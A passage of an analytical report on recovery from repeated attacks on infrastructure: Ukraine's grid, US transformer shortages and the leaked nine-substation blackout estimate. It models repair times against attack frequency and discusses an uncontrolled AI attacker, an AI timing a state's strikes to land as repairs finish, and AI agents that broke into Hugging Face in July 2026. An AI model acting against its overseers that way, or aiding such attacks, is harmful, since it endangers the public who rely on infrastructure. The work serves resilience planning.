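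The type of target also matters. Electricity resembles fuel more than ball bearings, because much of it comes from large fixed plants and nobody can store months of it. Backup generators can partly replace those plants, but they run on stored fuel, which helps only if it outlasts the attack.

Finally, the Allies only had to suppress production at Leuna until their armies could occupy it. Keeping that one plant at 9% of capacity took almost a year of raids, and crews were still restoring it to a fifth of normal output at the end. An AI attacker with no way to follow up its attacks would have to continue them for as long as people were willing to keep making repairs.

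## Ukraine's power system under repeated air attack since 2022

Russia began systematic air attacks on Ukraine's power system in September 2022 and was still carrying them out in early December 2026. It has changed its targets several times and hit sites again while crews were repairing them. Ukraine's government also accuses it of targeting the crews. The campaign is the closest modern case to an adaptive attack on physical infrastructure.

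The outcome is less clear-cut than at Leuna. Most Ukrainian households had fairly steady electricity again by mid-March 2026, after the worst winter of the war, but by December most regions were back to rationing power.

### How the targets changed

DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, counts at least 64 massive attacks (coordinated strikes with tens to hundreds of missiles and drones) by early 2026 and groups them into four campaigns. Before the first campaign, Russia had mainly attacked oil refineries and fuel depots.

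| Campaign | Main targets that Russia added |
|---|---|
| September 2022 to March 2023 | high-voltage substations, thermal and hydroelectric power plants |
| March to August 2024 | gas storage |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | gas production |
| From July 2025 | district heating, substations that connect nuclear plants, lines that carry imported electricity |

Russia's first campaign caused a nationwide grid collapse on 23 November 2022, when most consumers lost power. Later campaigns were much heavier. Russia used about 2,800 missiles and drones in massive attacks from 2022 to 2024, and about 12,800 in 2025 and early 2026.

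Pauses of a year, three months and about four months separated the campaigns, although smaller strikes continued almost daily. Leuna's crews had one 40-day pause in almost a year of raids. Ukraine's longer pauses probably help explain why its grid has survived.

Some of Russia's changes of target had little to do with Ukraine's repairs. Russia concentrated on gas from July to early November 2025, ahead of the heating season, and shifted to electricity and heat as the weather turned cold. It could have planned that shift in advance from the seasons alone. The clearest response to Ukraine's defences came a year later, when Russia began to aim at the equipment around shielded transformers.

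Nuclear plants supply more than half of Ukraine's electricity. Russia has not struck the reactors that Ukraine still controls, but it has hit substations that carry their power to the grid. At least seven such attacks in the fourth campaign forced reactors to reduce output or shut down. Such an attack can remove a lot of power at once, but the reactor is undamaged and can resume normal output once it has a safe connection.

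### The winter of 2025–26

Ukraine's energy ministry counted nearly 6,000 attacks on the energy system in the first four years of the full-scale war, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) by OSW, a Warsaw think tank that studies eastern Europe. In the eight weeks from 1 January 2026, Russia launched 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the facilities of Ukrenergo, the national grid operator.

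Over that heating season, Russia damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, more than half of what had been available before the winter. Almost every power plant except the nuclear ones took some damage. According to DiXi Group, demand on 15 January was about 18 GW, but the system could supply only about 11 GW. Ukraine declared an emergency in the electricity sector the next day.

When supply falls short, Ukrenergo rotates power cuts among districts on a published hourly timetable. On 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2025) announced that it could not yet return to these timetables in eastern Kyiv, several districts around the capital and the Odesa region. It added that Russia had hit some facilities repeatedly and that each restoration took a lot of time and resources.

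Rotating outages make restoration time hard to define. If every household has power for part of the day, there is no point at which a given share of users has had power restored. The share of demand the system can meet is a better measure, and on 15 January it was about 61%.

Heat was harder to replace than electricity. Combined heat and power plants in large Ukrainian cities generate electricity and heat water that is piped to apartment blocks. Electricity can be imported, but the hot water has to come from nearby. In early February 2026, Russian strikes completely destroyed Kyiv's Darnytska plant, and according to OSW, about 1,100 apartment buildings permanently lost their heat supply. Multi-day outages several times left about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment buildings without heat, affecting some 2 million people.

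The interruptions also caused further damage. Buildings without heat had to drain their pipes, which often burst when hot water returned and flooded the floors below. Repeatedly switching electrical equipment off and on wears it out faster. On 31 January, failures spread across seven Ukrainian regions and Moldova. In the backlog model, some of the new damage *a* therefore comes from earlier outages, so it can continue for a while after the attacker stops.

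### Why most of the power came back by March

Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* (2026) reports that Kyiv and the surrounding area had no outages in the second week of March. The national shortfall had dropped from between 5 and 6 GW to 1 GW, which still meant cuts of up to four hours a day in some places. OSW found that from mid-March the country had some days without restrictions, and that outages after new strikes lasted only a few hours. Most households had nearly normal service again about two months after the January emergency, while the attacks continued.

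This was a remarkable recovery for a country that had just lost half of its available generating capacity. It is evidence against the claim that repeated attacks make recovery impossible.

Repairs were quick partly because most of the weapons were drones, which carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility. Crews can usually repair drone damage in several to a dozen hours. They also took parts from other power plants, searched Europe for transformers and turbines, and brought back some thermal plants that the industry had considered lost a year earlier. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, had up to 4,000 people on repairs and said that 97% of the damage was either repaired or under repair. That figure can make the recovery look more complete than it was, since "under repair" could cover a plant that needs another year.

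Imports covered about 20% of Ukraine's electricity use during the winter, and Hungary supplied nearly half of them in February. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop their electricity exports in a dispute over Russian oil, but neither restricted them. Imports also continued despite Russian strikes on transmission lines in western Ukraine.

The weather helped too. Temperatures in Kyiv rose from as low as −15°C in winter to 12°C in March, which cut demand, and solar panels produced more as the days lengthened. Imports fell from about 45,000 MWh a day in February to about 25,000 in March, so the improvement must have come from lower demand and more domestic generation. The published figures do not show how much of it was due to repairs, so a planner should not treat the two months as a pure measure of repair speed.

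Small generators made the system harder to attack. Owners connected more than 5,000 small and renewable installations in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Some towns restarted boiler houses from the 1930s to 1950s. The government planned another 1.5 GW of scattered capacity for 2026, in units of several to several dozen megawatts. At 10 MW each, that would be 150 separate sites, whereas three plants in Kyiv provided almost as much before the war.

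Other sectors recovered in similar ways. Strikes in October 2025 temporarily cut gas output by 40–60%, yet production for all of 2025 was only about 7% lower than in 2024. Russia disabled Ukraine's only working oil refinery and kept destroying fuel depots, so traders bought almost all of the country's petrol and diesel abroad, and imports rose by 8.3% in 2025. *The winter war* (Popova, 2026) reports that when Russia began systematic strikes on supermarket warehouses in 2026, shops had fewer goods in August but had largely recovered by mid-September.

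These quick recoveries were expensive. The gas producers' combined net profit fell by 79% in 2025, and OSW thinks the largest made a loss mainly because it had to buy equipment for repairs. A company that runs out of money will eventually lose repair capacity even if it has enough crews.

The lost generating capacity came back much more slowly than household supply. The government planned to repair 4 GW and build 1.5 GW over the summer, enough to replace about 60% of the 9 GW lost. The real gap may have been smaller, because some of the 9 GW was probably only lightly damaged and repaired within days. But the capacity of Kyiv's three large heat and power plants fell from about 1.3 GW before the war to about 0.5 GW by October 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia plans winter strikes to cut off electricity, heat, and water* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times.

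### Running out of equipment that fits

Within weeks of the 2022 invasion, Oleksiy Povolotskiy was in charge of finding replacements for DTEK's damaged equipment. Kyiv Independent's *Destroy. Fix. Repeat* (2025) describes how he and his colleagues started by guessing the email addresses of their counterparts in Europe. They built a long list of suppliers, and more than 30 countries donated equipment worth over €1 billion through a common fund.

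By November 2025 the contacts had much less to offer. Povolotskiy warned that reserves of compatible equipment could run out within a year and compared the work to "mopping the floor while the tap is still running". The energy ministry's reserves of used equipment were also low.

Much of Europe's grid equipment was unusable in Ukraine because the Ukrainian grid relies heavily on 330 and 750 kV lines, while most European grids use other voltages. DTEK turned down two Swiss transformers worth $10 million each because they were incompatible, and its search teams found nothing suitable in German power plants. It started looking in Africa and the Middle East for equipment built to Soviet specifications. The shortage is worst at 750 kV, which very few countries use. Vitaliy Zaichenko, the head of Ukrenergo, said his company had used up nearly all the usable second-hand stock.

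The remaining option is new equipment. Zaichenko said manufacturers take up to three months to produce lower-voltage equipment and up to a year for 750 kV equipment. Competition from buyers in other countries can lengthen the wait. Ukrainian factories can deliver some items sooner, but they are short of workers and cannot make others, such as gas compressors.

Donors were also becoming more cautious. After people reported drones over several European countries in 2025, governments began to worry about attacks on their own grids. The Polish energy analyst Wojciech Jakobik said this change in priorities might be affecting some deliveries to Ukraine. Stockton had predicted that utilities would keep their crews at home during a nationwide attack. In this case, the possibility of an attack seems to have led some countries to keep their spares.

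Povolotskiy wants a warehouse outside Ukraine that could deliver new equipment within one or two weeks of a mass attack. Russia could not bomb it without attacking another country. The main obstacle is money, since some local distribution companies were 30% short of their planned budgets for 2025.

By September 2026 the government was at least building up stocks of smaller equipment. Babel's *They will attack electricity, heat and water* reports that the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said he expected a triple supply of items such as insulators, cables and switches. These help with fast repairs but do not replace a 750 kV transformer.

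### Why the repair time matters so much

Spare stock matters far more under repeated attack than after a single strike. Suppose that every hit stops a site, that crews need *D* days to repair it, and that a new hit during the repair makes them start again. The site is then working only if nobody has hit it in the past *D* days. If hits come at random, once every *T* days on average, the share of the time that it works is

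e^(−*D*/*T*).

The table applies this to repair times from the Ukrainian campaign, using invented intervals between hits. The four-day repair comes from the Kyiv region in November 2026. The two-week repair assumes that the proposed warehouse exists and that installation adds little time.

| Repair | Days needed | Hit every 90 days | Hit every 30 days | Hit every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical drone damage | 0.5 | 99% | 98% | 95% |
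| Heavier damage near Kyiv | 4 | 96% | 88% | 67% |
| Replacement from a warehouse abroad | 14 | 86% | 63% | 25% |
| Newly made lower-voltage equipment | 90 | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |

A site hit every 30 days works 5% of the time if it needs newly made parts after each hit, and 63% of the time if it can draw on the warehouse. The warehouse would save 76 days after a single strike, but with strikes this frequent it keeps the site working most of the time.

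The formula can understate time in service, because crews rarely lose all their progress and a partly damaged substation can often carry some power. It can also overstate it, because it assumes that the attacker strikes at random. An attacker that watches the repairs can wait until the site is working again before each strike, which reduces the share of time in service to 1 − *D*/*T*. With four-day repairs and a hit every ten days, perfect timing lowers the share only from 67% to 60%. With a hit every four days, it lowers the share from 37% to zero.

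### Strikes overtake repairs in autumn 2026

By late September 2026, Ukraine had prepared for the next winter by building more than 200 concrete structures to protect priority sites. Shmyhal said the winter should be no harder than the last one. The government expected generating capacity to rise from a little more than 15 GW at the end of summer to 21 GW by the end of the year, which would be enough for a peak like the previous winter's 18 GW.

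The attacks became more frequent. The ministry's count of nearly 6,000 over four years averages about four a day. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) reports the ministry's later count of more than 1,000 strikes between the start of September and 21 November, or about 12 a day. The ministry may have counted differently each time, but the rise is probably too large for that to explain it.

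On 3 November, Russia carried out the year's biggest mass attack on energy facilities up to then and stopped generation at three DTEK power plants, according to Culverwell (2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*). Nine days later, Mukhina (2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*) reported that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. Around Kyiv, Russia damaged ten DTEK facilities in one week and cut power to more than 203,000 families, and repairs took four days while the strikes continued, according to Mukhina (2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*).

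These are signs that *a* had caught up with *r*, at least in some regions. Oleksandr Danylyuk, of the British defence institute RUSI, told ABC News that Russia was coordinating its strikes on energy, transport and heating, and was overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage.

Russia had also adapted to the new shields. In late November, Ukrenergo said Ukraine had protected its big autotransformers fairly well, so Russia was attacking the smaller equipment around them (Katola, 2026, *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs*). Cluster warheads spread damage across a substation and often hit switches and relays, which take a long time to replace because new ones are slow to arrive. As at Leuna, damage to many smaller parts can stop a site whose main machinery is intact.

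The shielding was probably still worthwhile, because a switch is much easier to make and move than an autotransformer, and the reserve that Shmyhal described included switches. But Ukraine had to choose what to protect first, and Russia could see what it had chosen. According to Mukhina's second article, only a third of transformers had shields. That is compatible with Ukrenergo's statement if engineers covered the largest units first, but it also means that many transformers were still exposed.

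Shmyhal said on 3 December that workers had restored power to almost 15 million consumers in November, according to Ukrinform's *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці* (2026). This total presumably counts a household again each time its power comes back. If so, it is evidence both of fast repairs and of how often they had to be repeated. Russia made more than 40 further strikes in the first three days of December.

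Vivdych (2026) reported in *Fix it, get hit again* that Ukrenergo extended round-the-clock outages to most regions for 4 December. Ukrinform described the cuts as scheduled, so households were presumably losing power in turn, at all hours, rather than all at once. On 5 December the Dnipropetrovsk region was returning to such a schedule after a large blackout (Ukrinform, *На Дніпропетровщині після масштабного знеструмлення повертають графіки відключень світла*, 2026), so crews could still undo the worst outages.

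It is too early to know whether Shmyhal's forecast was wrong. The coldest months had not begun, and a year earlier some regions already had scheduled power cuts of up to 12 hours a day.

### Strikes on repair crews

Shmyhal also said on 3 December that Russia was slowing restoration by deliberately hitting repair crews with repeat strikes. Ten days earlier, President Volodymyr Zelensky had said that Russia was attacking energy sites again while they were being repaired and that people had died, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зеленський*. On 5 December, Regionews.UA's *Російські удари знеструмили шість областей* reported that strikes had wounded energy workers.

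There is better evidence for the repeat strikes and the casualties than for an intention to kill repair workers. A missile aimed at a half-repaired switchyard endangers the people working there whether or not the attacker wants to kill them. Ukrainian officials also have a reason to emphasise the worst interpretation, because they are asking allies for air defence. Intent matters less for recovery time than for a war crimes trial, because crews have to take cover either way.

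When repair crews take cover, *r* falls even if the strike misses. In September 2026, air-raid alerts in Kyiv sounded every day and almost continuously, according to Popova. If crews had stopped for every alert, they would have done hardly any work. If they instead lose a third of their working time to sheltering, a four-day repair takes six days. With a hit every ten days, the site is then in service 55% of the time instead of 67%, although the attacker has used no extra weapons on it.

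On 10 September, Kyiv responded to the constant air-raid alerts with a two-level system. Most businesses and institutions now stay open when only drones are approaching and close for missiles. This keeps more of the city working, at some extra risk to the people who stay. Repair managers face the same trade-off, and they probably have no good answer while crews work in the open.

Russia has also made it harder to move around Kyiv, where repair crews and spare parts use the same bridges as other traffic. Meduza's *The New York Times obtains a purported Russian plan* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Russia deliberately struck a bridge over the Dnipro in the city for the first time since the invasion began, and that traffic restrictions the next day caused huge jams.

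### Missiles and air defence

An AI working only through computer networks could not have done most of this damage. Physical strikes levelled the Darnytska plant, while the 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid caused outages of hours. Russia needed missiles, thousands of drones and the factories that make them to force Ukraine to search three continents for transformers. Even with all of those, it had not managed in four years to keep the country without power. An AI without a state's arsenal would need weapons or human accomplices, and defenders would have chances to intervene as it tried to get them.

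Air defences have to stop each weapon separately. Popova reports that Ukraine's small mobile units shoot down 95–99% of ordinary attack drones but no more than 40–60% of the newer jet-powered ones. The share that gets past those units is therefore at least eight times as large for the jet-powered drones. People defending computer systems have an advantage here, because one software fix can close a weakness on every machine that installs it. They lose much of that advantage if the attacker can find new weaknesses as fast as they fix old ones.

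Air defence also depends on limited stocks. Ukraine relies on PAC-3 interceptors for the American Patriot system to stop ballistic missiles, and had received about 650 since 2022. According to OSW, armed forces fired more PAC-3s in the first two weeks of the war in Iran that began in February 2026 than manufacturers produce in a year, which is roughly 620. The war in Iran thus reduced Ukraine's ability to protect its repairs. In a worldwide AI attack, defenders might likewise compete for the same few incident responders and clean computers.

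The defenders in Ukraine had months to adapt. One volunteer air-defence unit began training interceptor-drone pilots in mid-spring 2026, and most had qualified by the end of summer. By then they also needed faster interceptors to counter jet-powered drones, which developers had only just finished testing. Russia also took months to change its attacks, because it had to design and build new weapons. An AI could change a software attack in hours, but a utility would still need a summer to pour concrete.

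### Safe countries next door

Neighbouring countries supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity in winter. Ukraine also imported almost all of its petrol and diesel, from a wide range of suppliers, and much of its repair equipment. Russia attacked these supplies only once they were inside Ukraine. The plan that Ukraine says it obtained from the Russian defence ministry begins with strikes on substations near the western border to stop electricity imports. The New York Times could not verify that the document was genuine. If it is, Russian planners considered outside help important enough to attack first.

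An attacker working through computer networks could disrupt a Polish refinery or a German transformer factory about as easily as a Ukrainian substation, and it might not fear retaliation as Russia presumably does. Planners elsewhere should be less willing to count on safe foreign suppliers than on any other advantage Ukraine had. The proposed warehouse abroad would still hold its transformers after a cyberattack, but someone would have to find them, transport them and trust their control software.

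Russia has also avoided striking the reactors themselves, probably for fear of the consequences. An AI outside anyone's control might not be deterred by them, although a nuclear plant's physical safety systems would limit what it could do through software.

DiXi Group estimates that Russia had occupied, damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of Ukraine's pre-war generating capacity, yet on 15 January 2026 the system could still meet about 61% of demand. Imports and reduced consumption explain part of this, but Ukraine must also have started with far more capacity than it needed, and its crews had years of practice repairing attack damage. A country with little spare capacity, whose crews had only ever repaired storm damage, might do worse even against a weaker attacker.

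The most worrying combination may be an AI that helps a state choose when and where to use its missiles. It could help the state time each strike to land just as repairs finish. This timing would add little where crews can fix the damage in half a day. At one hit every ten days, such a site would work 95% of the time whether the strikes were perfectly timed or random. Timing would matter much more at sites that wait weeks for parts. If a replacement takes two weeks and the attacker can strike once every two weeks, random strikes leave the site working 37% of the time, while perfectly timed strikes keep it permanently out of service.

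## Large power transformers and the analysis of nine substations

Ukrainian crews could usually repair drone damage within a day, but new equipment for the country's highest-voltage lines took up to a year to make. American utilities wait even longer for a large power transformer, about two and a half years on average in 2026. The most alarming published estimate for the US grid is from a government memo leaked in 2014, which predicted a nationwide blackout of at least 18 months if attackers destroyed nine substations and a transformer manufacturer. The estimate is probably so long because transformers are slow to replace.

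### Why a replacement takes years

GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) defines a large transformer as one with a capacity of at least 100 megavolt-amperes, roughly enough for a small city. Each can cost up to $10 million.

Manufacturers can't easily build large power transformers in advance, because engineers match each one to its substation. On average, manufacturers make only about 1.3 units of each design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026). A spare that fits one site may therefore be useless at another.

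Few factories build large power transformers. A 2020 government count found five manufacturers in the United States, and the country still imports about 80% of its supply, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). Building the transformers takes a lot of skilled labour, and new workers need special training.

A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which wastes little energy as its magnetic field reverses many times a second. Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) reports that only one US mill produces this steel. American transformer makers told GAO that the mill's steel did not meet their standards. Foreign mills were meanwhile switching to a different steel for electric cars. Smaller parts can also delay an order. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace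 With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that connect a transformer to its power lines.

A finished transformer is also hard to move. One utility told GAO that it paid more than $400,000 to truck one about 275 miles. The heaviest units travel on special rail cars, and only ten of these served the US electrical industry in April 2023. The route also needs bridges and rail spurs that can bear the weight, although decades may pass between deliveries.

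### Lead times from 2023 to 2026

Published lead times, measured from order to delivery, range from one year to seven, partly because some are averages and others are the worst case reported. Many of the averages come from one consulting firm, Wood Mackenzie. Its figures appear in the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by executives who advise the US president, and in *Transformers in 2026*, an article in the trade magazine POWER. Among later sources, pv magazine (2026) quotes an upper limit from PwC analysts, and Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026) gives a typical wait.

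| Date | Lead time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 18 to 36 months, up from 12 to 18 | one large utility's experience | GAO |
| August 2023 | 2 to 4 years | quotes to another utility | GAO |
| June 2024 | 120 weeks (2.3 years) | average | National Infrastructure Advisory Council |
| June 2024 | 80 to 210 weeks (1.5 to 4 years) | range for large units | National Infrastructure Advisory Council |
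| June 2024 | 5 years | extreme, from one US factory | National Infrastructure Advisory Council |
| Spring 2025 | 128 weeks (2.5 years) | average for power transformers | POWER |
| Spring 2025 | 144 weeks (2.8 years) | average for units at power plants | POWER |
| May 2026 | up to 4 years | extreme for high-capacity units | pv magazine |
| November 2026 | 2.5 years | average | Climate Leadership Council |
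| November 2026 | more than 2 years | typical | Tuddenham |

Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* put the average lead time at about 50 weeks in 2021. By 2024 it had more than doubled, and it seems to have changed little since. The Climate Leadership Council's figure may come from the same surveys, so it may not be independent confirmation.

These averages probably understate the wait for the biggest units, because the advisory council counts any transformer that operates above 34.5 kV as large, including many too small to meet GAO's definition. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) also groups lead times by transformer type rather than voltage. *Material and Equipment Unavailability*, from MRO, the body that oversees grid reliability in the American Midwest, reports that the wait for large substation transformers rose from one or two years before 2020 to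 more than five in 2024, with extremes of over seven years for some critical components.

New factories should help, though not soon and not equally for all sizes. Hitachi plans to have the country's largest plant for large power transformers running in Virginia by 2028, and Siemens Energy expects to start production in North Carolina in early 2027. Another Hitachi plant, in Mississippi, will make units of up to 160 megavolt-amperes and 230 kV (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*), so it won't supply transformers for the highest transmission voltages.

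Demand is growing too, largely because of data centres. Tuddenham describes a Johns Hopkins University model in which the United States is almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25% short if a trade dispute also cuts off materials. In the same model, there is no shortage if demand grows modestly.

### A shortage or a buying habit

Some brokers say there is no real shortage even now. Patrick Tarver, who buys transformers from factories around the world and resells them, told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the initial drawings. He blames the long waits on utilities' lists of approved vendors and on internal rules that stop other suppliers from reaching anyone who could place an order.

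Tarver has an interest in this argument, since he adds 12% to 15% to the factory price. He also starts counting lead time later than most, once the drawings are approved, and that approval takes time. POWER found his claim hard to verify and pointed out that utilities have to meet testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content rules. Experience also gives utilities some reason for caution, as one that turned to newer foreign manufacturers told GAO that the quality of their transformers was less consistent.

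Tarver also says that manufacturers exaggerate the scarcity of materials to raise prices. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that suppliers' margins on power transformers have quadrupled, which is consistent with Tarver's claim, but margins would also rise in a real shortage.

A large part of today's lead time is presumably spent waiting behind other orders. After a disaster, a government could move replacements to the front of the queue, and utilities could relax their purchasing rules. Tarver's 12 to 14 months is then a plausible, if optimistic, estimate for the first replacements. Even 12 months is longer than Puerto Rico's whole recovery from Hurricane Maria.

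### The nine substations

In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an unpublished analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between US states. According to NPR's summary, saboteurs could black out the whole country for weeks or months by disabling nine of its 55,000 substations. They would have to attack all three of the country's separate electric systems, and the danger would be greatest when the grid was already under stress, such as on a hot summer day.

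The 18-month estimate assumes that the attackers destroy a transformer manufacturer as well as nine substations. It comes from a memo, quoted by Utility Dive, that summarises the analysis. Earlier in the same article, Utility Dive leaves out the manufacturer and attributes a blackout of 18 months or more to the loss of nine substations alone.

The network collapse and the length of the repairs are separate claims. A collapse can happen because electricity shifts to the surviving lines when a substation fails. If those lines overload, they disconnect too and pass their load to others. Suppose *k* equal routes each carry a share *u* of what they can bear. If *m* of them fail and the rest split the load evenly, each survivor carries

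*u* × *k* / (*k* − *m*).

If ten routes each carry 60% of their limit, losing three raises the others to 86%, and the grid keeps running. On a peak day, when each route carries 85%, losing the same three pushes the others to 121%, and more lines disconnect. Real current doesn't divide this evenly, but the example shows why the result depends so much on the time of year.

Losing a few very important substations at the worst moment could plausibly bring down a large grid. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in 2025 even without such damage. But Spain was meeting nearly all of its demand again within a day, so a collapse alone does not explain an 18-month blackout.

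### From a collapse to 18 months

The entire country would stay dark for 18 months only if operators could not run any useful part of the grid without the nine substations. More than 99.9% of substations would still be standing. The nine would be far more important than average, so some regions could be short of power until new transformers arrived. But operators could restart the rest of the grid as separate islands and connect only as much demand as the surviving lines could carry. The published parts of the memo do not explain why this would fail everywhere.

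The assumption about the manufacturer is also odd, because about 80% of large power transformers come from abroad, and losing one American manufacturer would leave most of the supply intact. However, foreign manufacturers have other customers and might not put American orders first.

Eighteen months no longer looks extreme as an estimate of how long damaged substations would take to rebuild. The average transformer lead time in 2026 is a year longer, even with every factory working. The memo therefore probably overstates how long the whole country would be without power, but it may understate how long the worst-hit places would wait for full repair.

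Published criticism of the analysis did little to test it. Courthouse News reported that Cheryl LaFleur, the commission's acting chair, called publishing the analysis "highly irresponsible" because it could help attackers. She did not dispute the method. Another commissioner, John Norris, objected to the policy response rather than the modelling, telling reporters that the rush to write new security standards rested on "a very incomplete set of facts" about an earlier attack on a California substation.

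The commission kept the analysis confidential, so outsiders cannot check its main assumptions, including how heavily loaded the grid was, whether operators could cut off some customers in time to save the rest, and whether a substation counted as lost if some of its transformers still worked. The press accounts also leave it unclear how much it mattered which nine substations were lost. Utility Dive wrote that any nine of 30 critical substations would be enough, which is hard to reconcile with the need to strike all three electric systems.

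### Seventeen damaged transformers and no blackout

Norris had in mind the April 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation near San Jose. Snipers apparently shot at its transformers and knocked out 17 of them. Operators rerouted power around the site and avoided a local blackout. The damage cost more than $15 million, according to GAO, and repairs took 27 days, according to press reports at the time.

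No customers lost power in the Metcalf attack, but repairs took nearly four weeks. Nobody could have built 17 new transformers in 27 days, so crews must have repaired most of the damaged ones or used spares. The case is good evidence that a grid can lose a whole substation without a blackout, but weaker evidence about what happens when transformers are beyond repair.

A smaller attack in North Carolina in December 2022 affected customers much more severely. It disabled two transformers, and the Niskanen Center's *Powering the nation* reports that 45,000 customers went without heat and running water for up to three days. The size of an outage therefore depends less on how many transformers are damaged than on whether electricity can be rerouted around the damage.

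The commission's analysis concerned attacks on several substations at once on a day of peak demand, so the Metcalf attack, which hit one substation in a mild month, doesn't refute it. The commission concluded from Metcalf that attackers do not need to be sophisticated to cause significant damage.

### Spares and sharing programmes

Most of the ten utilities whose officials GAO interviewed keep spare equipment, including transformers, so Fortune's claim that no replacements are waiting in a warehouse if a specialised transformer fails is too sweeping. Some utilities keep "cold" spares in storage, and others run "hot" spares, which are connected to the grid but not needed in normal conditions. A utility may also be able to move a transformer from a less important substation to a critical one. This restores the more valuable service first but leaves the less important substation without that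 transformer.

Other utilities told GAO that they could not afford a spare, even where their transformers were critical to the whole grid. A spare kept next to the working unit can be lost in the same attack. One utility built bulletproof walls around a transformer but found them too expensive to use across its system.

American utilities can draw on each other's spare transformers through voluntary industry programmes such as the Spare Transformer Equipment Program and RESTORE, which is regional. These programmes work well when failures are unrelated. Suppose twenty utilities use compatible transformers and each has a 5% chance of losing one in a given year. Three shared spares would cover every loss in about 98% of years. Without sharing, each utility would need to buy its own spare. But if a coordinated attack destroyed one transformer at each of ten utilities, the three shared spares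 would leave seven utilities waiting for replacements to be built.

That calculation assumes that every spare fits, but much of the European equipment available to Ukraine did not. It also assumes that owners would still lend their spares during a nationwide attack.

A federal stockpile would have some of the same problems. Utilities and manufacturers told GAO that a stockpile would need many types of transformer, and that government purchases could lengthen the queue for everyone else. The advisory council instead proposed a "virtual" reserve, with the government as buyer of last resort. This might also reassure manufacturers, who have been slow to expand because demand has collapsed after past booms.

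The National Academies recommended in their report on terrorism and the grid that the country build and store universal transformers for emergencies. Each could stand in for any of many custom designs until the permanent replacement arrived, though it might be less efficient. In December 2024 the Department of Energy selected nine projects to develop more flexible transformers, with over $20 million in funding, but it was still negotiating the awards in April 2026.

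Smaller utilities suggested to GAO that the government should keep a reserve of mobile substations, which carry a transformer on a flatbed trailer. These could help a town that has lost its local substation, but they are unlikely to replace a major substation because their transformers can differ greatly from the large ones on the transmission grid.

Progress on wider plans has been slow. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Department of Energy set timetables for easing the supply problems and for helping more utilities join sharing programmes. GAO says both recommendations were still open after the department's May 2026 updates. The department was developing a website to help utilities find equipment that could substitute for their own, but gave no completion date. According to MRO, reliability standards require utilities to assess the risk from equipment with lead times of more than a year,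 but do not require them to have a firm solution in place.

### Partial service through surviving lines

A region that has lost some of its capacity can still supply most of its electricity, because demand is at its peak only part of the time.

Suppose a region's demand varies evenly between 500 and 1,000 MW, and damage leaves lines that can carry only 800 MW. Demand exceeds that limit 40% of the time, by 100 MW on average. The region therefore loses about 5% of the electricity it would have used, although the limit is 20% below peak demand. The loss is smaller if customers can shift some of their use to hours of lower demand. If the lines can carry only 500 MW, the region loses a third of its electricity and has to cut off some customers almost all the time.

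With partial service, a two-year repair can therefore mean two years of rationing, which is much easier to live with than a blackout. But the surviving transformers run closer to their limits, so any new failure is more likely to cut people off. Large power transformers in use in the United States were already 38 years old on average in a 2020 government study, close to or beyond their design life.

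### Damage from a distance or delays in supply

GAO states that cyberattacks can damage transformers and can also disable a site's physical security systems, exposing it to other kinds of attack. It lists cyberattacks among the rare, severe events after which large power transformers could take years to replace. Past attacks, however, give little reason to expect such damage on a large scale. Neither the 2015 nor the 2016 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid is known to have destroyed a transformer.

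The advisory council calls dependence on foreign transformers and components a significant national security risk, and GAO notes that concerns about the cybersecurity of foreign equipment complicate purchases. But both discuss supply mainly as a problem of manufacturing and trade, and neither concludes that an attacker would do more harm by disrupting orders, factories or transport than by damaging equipment.

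A short disruption to transformer factories would probably delay recovery only slightly. Suppose a disaster has destroyed 60 transformers, and factories deliver the first five replacements after 14 months and five more every month after that. The last five arrive after 25 months. If a cyberattack stops every factory for five weeks, about as long as Maersk took to restore its core systems, the last delivery comes after 26 months. If factories instead work at half speed throughout the delivery period, the last transformers arrive after 36 months. An attacker would have to sustain the disruption to cause a delay that long, and factory owners would have many months to find and stop it.

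Transformer factories may also depend less on computers than most factories do, because workers still build each unit largely by hand. But they would presumably still need designs and test results they could trust, and a manufacturer that doubted either might have to recheck finished units before shipping them.

A supply disruption alone would not cause blackouts at first, since the transformers already in service would keep working. It would delay the replacement of transformers that failed from age or in storms, and the effect would build up slowly. It would matter most after a war, a storm or sabotage had destroyed many transformers and used up the spares.

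## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents and the clean-up at Hugging Face

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 damaged no equipment, so the company could rebuild its servers by loading clean software onto them. A utility that loses a large transformer, by contrast, may wait years for a replacement. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, largely because its staff could not tell which of the files the agents left behind were dangerous.

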